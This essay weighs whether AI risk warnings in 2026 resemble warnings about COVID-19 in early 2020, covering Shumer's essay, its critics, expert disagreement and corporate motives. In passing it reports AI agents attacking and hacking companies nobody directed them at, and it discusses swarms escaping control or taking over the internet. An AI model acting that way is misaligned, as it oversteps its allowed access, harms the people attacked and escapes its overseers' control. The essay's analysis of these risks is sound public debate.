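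Shumer runs OthersideAI, which sells an AI writing assistant, and most of his evidence came from his own work. He would describe an app to an AI system, leave for four hours and return to a finished product. He expected lawyers, accountants and others who work at screens to have the same experience within one to five years, and thought the capability for "massive disruption" could exist by the end of 2026. His essay was mainly about jobs, but comparing AI to a disease that killed millions could easily suggest something worse than job losses.

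Nothing like March 2020 followed in the next three weeks or by the autumn. AI became much more capable, but offices stayed open and there was no mass unemployment. Shumer's longer forecast, of one to five years, could still come true.

Public attitudes toward AI also no longer resemble the public mood of February 2020. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which most Americans believed AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% held that view in October. Krakovna expected people to keep dismissing the danger until late in a takeoff, so either she was too pessimistic or we are already late in one.

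John Coogan, who presents the technology show TBPN, objected in *AI Is Not Covid* that infections follow a logistic curve, growing exponentially at first and then leveling off as the virus runs out of people to infect. He expected AI to reach ordinary life in a series of such curves, with bottlenecks that give people time to adjust.

Infections do level off, but knowing this would not have helped anyone in February 2020, because growth on a logistic curve slows only in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. When 1% of the people who will ever be infected have been infected, the epidemic is still growing at 99% of its original rate. A ceiling on AI's growth is reassuring only if it is low, and nobody knows where it is. Coogan himself suggests that the energy used for AI could grow by a factor of about 10^15, or roughly 50 doublings, before reaching a physical limit.

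Coogan's other objection has held up better. He wrote that anyone could catch COVID-19, but AI will affect some jobs long before others. Patients still want a human to perform surgery, for example. One of his readers called AI "reverse COVID", because people who work with their hands and face to face have the least to fear. But COVID-19 was uneven too, since it was far more dangerous to the old than to the young. The objection also applies only to jobs, and an AI attack on hospitals would make surgeons some of the first people affected. Krystal Jackson, who works on AI security at the Institute for Security and Technology, told ABC7 that the next swarm might attack hospitals instead of Hugging Face.

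In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right* (2026), Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute argued that anyone who opens with a pandemic is bound to spread fear, and that frightened people press legislators to restrict AI. They described AI as a tool that anyone can direct, not an epidemic to "hunker down and wait out". Their examples included a father who used Google's Gemini to research his son's illness and find experts who could treat him.

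They were right about the opening, and Shumer later said that he had not meant to scare people. But he advised readers to use AI for an hour a day, save money if they could and be careful about taking on debt, which is hardly hunkering down. The public reaction has also been fairly measured. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. "A tool that people direct" is also an incomplete description of AI after a summer in which agents attacked companies that nobody had told them to attack.

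In *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, Pedro Pavón made the related objection that COVID-19 spread regardless of human institutions, while markets, regulation and organizational inertia all affect how AI spreads. This is a good reason to expect law firms to adopt AI more slowly than Shumer expected. It is less reassuring about an accident, because OpenAI's agents did not have to wait for anyone to adopt them. Pavón also wrote that nobody had needed a long essay to believe in COVID-19, but many people did in February 2020.

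### Feature by feature

| | COVID-19 in early 2020 | AI catastrophe, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Past examples | Several pandemics, plus SARS and MERS | No catastrophe, some small incidents |
| Countable measure of growth | Infections and deaths | Test results, but no count of harm |
| Speed of feedback | Weeks | Unknown |
| Protection open to individuals | Distance, masks, later vaccines | Very little |
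| Expert agreement | Broad by mid-March that the danger was serious | Divided |
| Interests of those who warn | Mostly officials and academics | Often the companies building AI |

The incidents of 2026 show that AI agents can do serious things nobody asked for, but not how often such an event would become a disaster, so they make up only a little for the lack of past AI catastrophes.

COVID-19 infections led to a fairly predictable number of deaths, but nobody can convert measurements of AI progress into harm in the same way. METR, a research group, tracks the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In March 2025 it reported that this length had been doubling about every seven months, and Amodei wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. A doubling in ability might cause no extra harm, or it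 might allow a swarm to escape for good. These curves are a good reason to expect much stronger systems soon, but expecting a catastrophe requires a separate argument.

Feedback is slower and less clear for AI than it was for the virus. Amodei's 12-month forecast ends in September 2027, but he wrote only that a swarm *could* be capable of taking over the internet by then, and the danger depends on the swarm being as misaligned as OpenAI's agents. A year without a takeover would therefore not prove him wrong. Testing whether a swarm can take over a simulated network would be a better check. Epidemiologists have no equally direct way to test how a new virus would spread through a country, so people who warn about AI have an advantage here, though they would need to contain the test better than OpenAI did.

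Shumer's advice to spend an hour a day with a chatbot is not equivalent to advice to wear a mask. He wrote that the advantage of learning AI early disappears once everyone has learned it. A mask, by contrast, is more useful when everyone wears one. The daily hour also wouldn't protect anyone from a swarm.

Experts still disagree about the risks of AI after the summer's incidents. Peter Slattery, a researcher at MIT, told ABC7 that he found it somewhat plausible that AI could escape human control, but that nobody knew whether AI could keep improving itself fast enough. Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University thought existential risk received too much attention for its likelihood, because shortages of chips and good data limit how far models can improve. He was much more worried that AI would help someone build a biological weapon. A speaker can therefore draw on more agreement when warning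 about misuse than when warning about loss of control.

### Does danger sell the product?

The September warnings began inside Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned and said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, publicly agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Days later, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his essay asking companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon agreed with him.

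Critics answered that such warnings are good for business. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) called existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. *The death of humanity* (Messer, 2026) said that everyone who sells the story of humanity's end is "selling you something". The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought that Amodei wanted to stop open-source AI (models that anyone can download) and concentrate power in his own company.

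In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), the most careful critic, believed that Amodei's concern was genuine but came second to his commercial ambitions. He argued that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals, that its proposals would require those rivals to adopt testing Anthropic already did, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also doubted that evaluators with desks at an AI company would stay independent without government backing, and compared them to the accountants who failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

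A commercial motive makes a warning weaker evidence of danger, but it does not make the danger less likely. Suppose a chief executive would issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not. A listener who thought there was a 10% chance that the danger was real should raise that to about 14% after hearing the warning. If the executive would issue it either way, the listener should stay at 10%. Some warnings also came from people with no commercial motive. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951, long before there were AI products to sell, that AI would eventually take control from humans.

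The charge fits some warnings better than others. A general statement that AI will soon be powerful enough to be dangerous may well impress investors. Basu reports that Anthropic, in its leaked prospectus, described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have legal reasons to list every risk in a prospectus, so this warning is weak evidence of either sincerity or salesmanship.

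Admitting that a current product has misbehaved is more likely to cost a company money. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If danger always helped sell the product, the executives would have had good reason to publicize those warnings. The same day, Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", although it was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Listeners have more reason to believe a company's specific admissions about its own systems than its general statements about the future.

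Coxon's resignation from a well-paid job removes much of the doubt about his honesty. It is weaker evidence of his competence as a forecaster, since someone can leave a job over a danger that turns out to be small. Health officials such as Nancy Messonnier had less need to prove their honesty this way, because few people thought they profited from the virus.

### Which lessons need the likeness

Some lessons from the pandemic apply to AI only if the two dangers behave alike. These include the argument that there are only days to act when cases are doubling, the advice to err on the alarming side, and the use of appeals to protect oneself or one's neighbours.

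Krakovna's lesson about institutions depends less on AI resembling a pandemic. It is based on how ministries treat any danger that has not yet arrived, and most of the evidence for it predates COVID-19. Dai's prediction doesn't require AI to resemble a virus either, because the same governments, political parties and news outlets would be involved. Both are still predictions from one pandemic, which some countries handled well.

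Overclaiming does harm whether or not AI resembles a pandemic. Listeners can seldom check a warning about either danger, so they judge the speaker by earlier warnings. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, thinks overclaiming has already hurt warnings about AI. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people drew the most attention, used language that sounded like religion or science fiction, and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, which made a backlash inevitable. He is not a neutral judge of people who wanted to stop companies like his. Listeners can now judge him by his own forecast about the internet. If closed trials in 2027 show that no swarm could come close to taking it over, he will have to say so as prominently as he gave the warning.
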